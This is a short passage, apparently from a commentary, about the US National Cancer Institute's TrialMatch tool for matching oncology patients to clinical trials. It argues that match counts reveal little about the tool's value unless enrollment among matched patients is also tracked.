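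The US National Cancer Institute is developing a matching tool, TrialMatch, to help oncologists find trials for their patients (The Cancer Letter's *NCI launches AI tool to help match patients to clinical trials* (2026)). If Jiang is right, the institute will learn little about the tool's value from the number of matches unless it also counts how many of the matched patients enroll.
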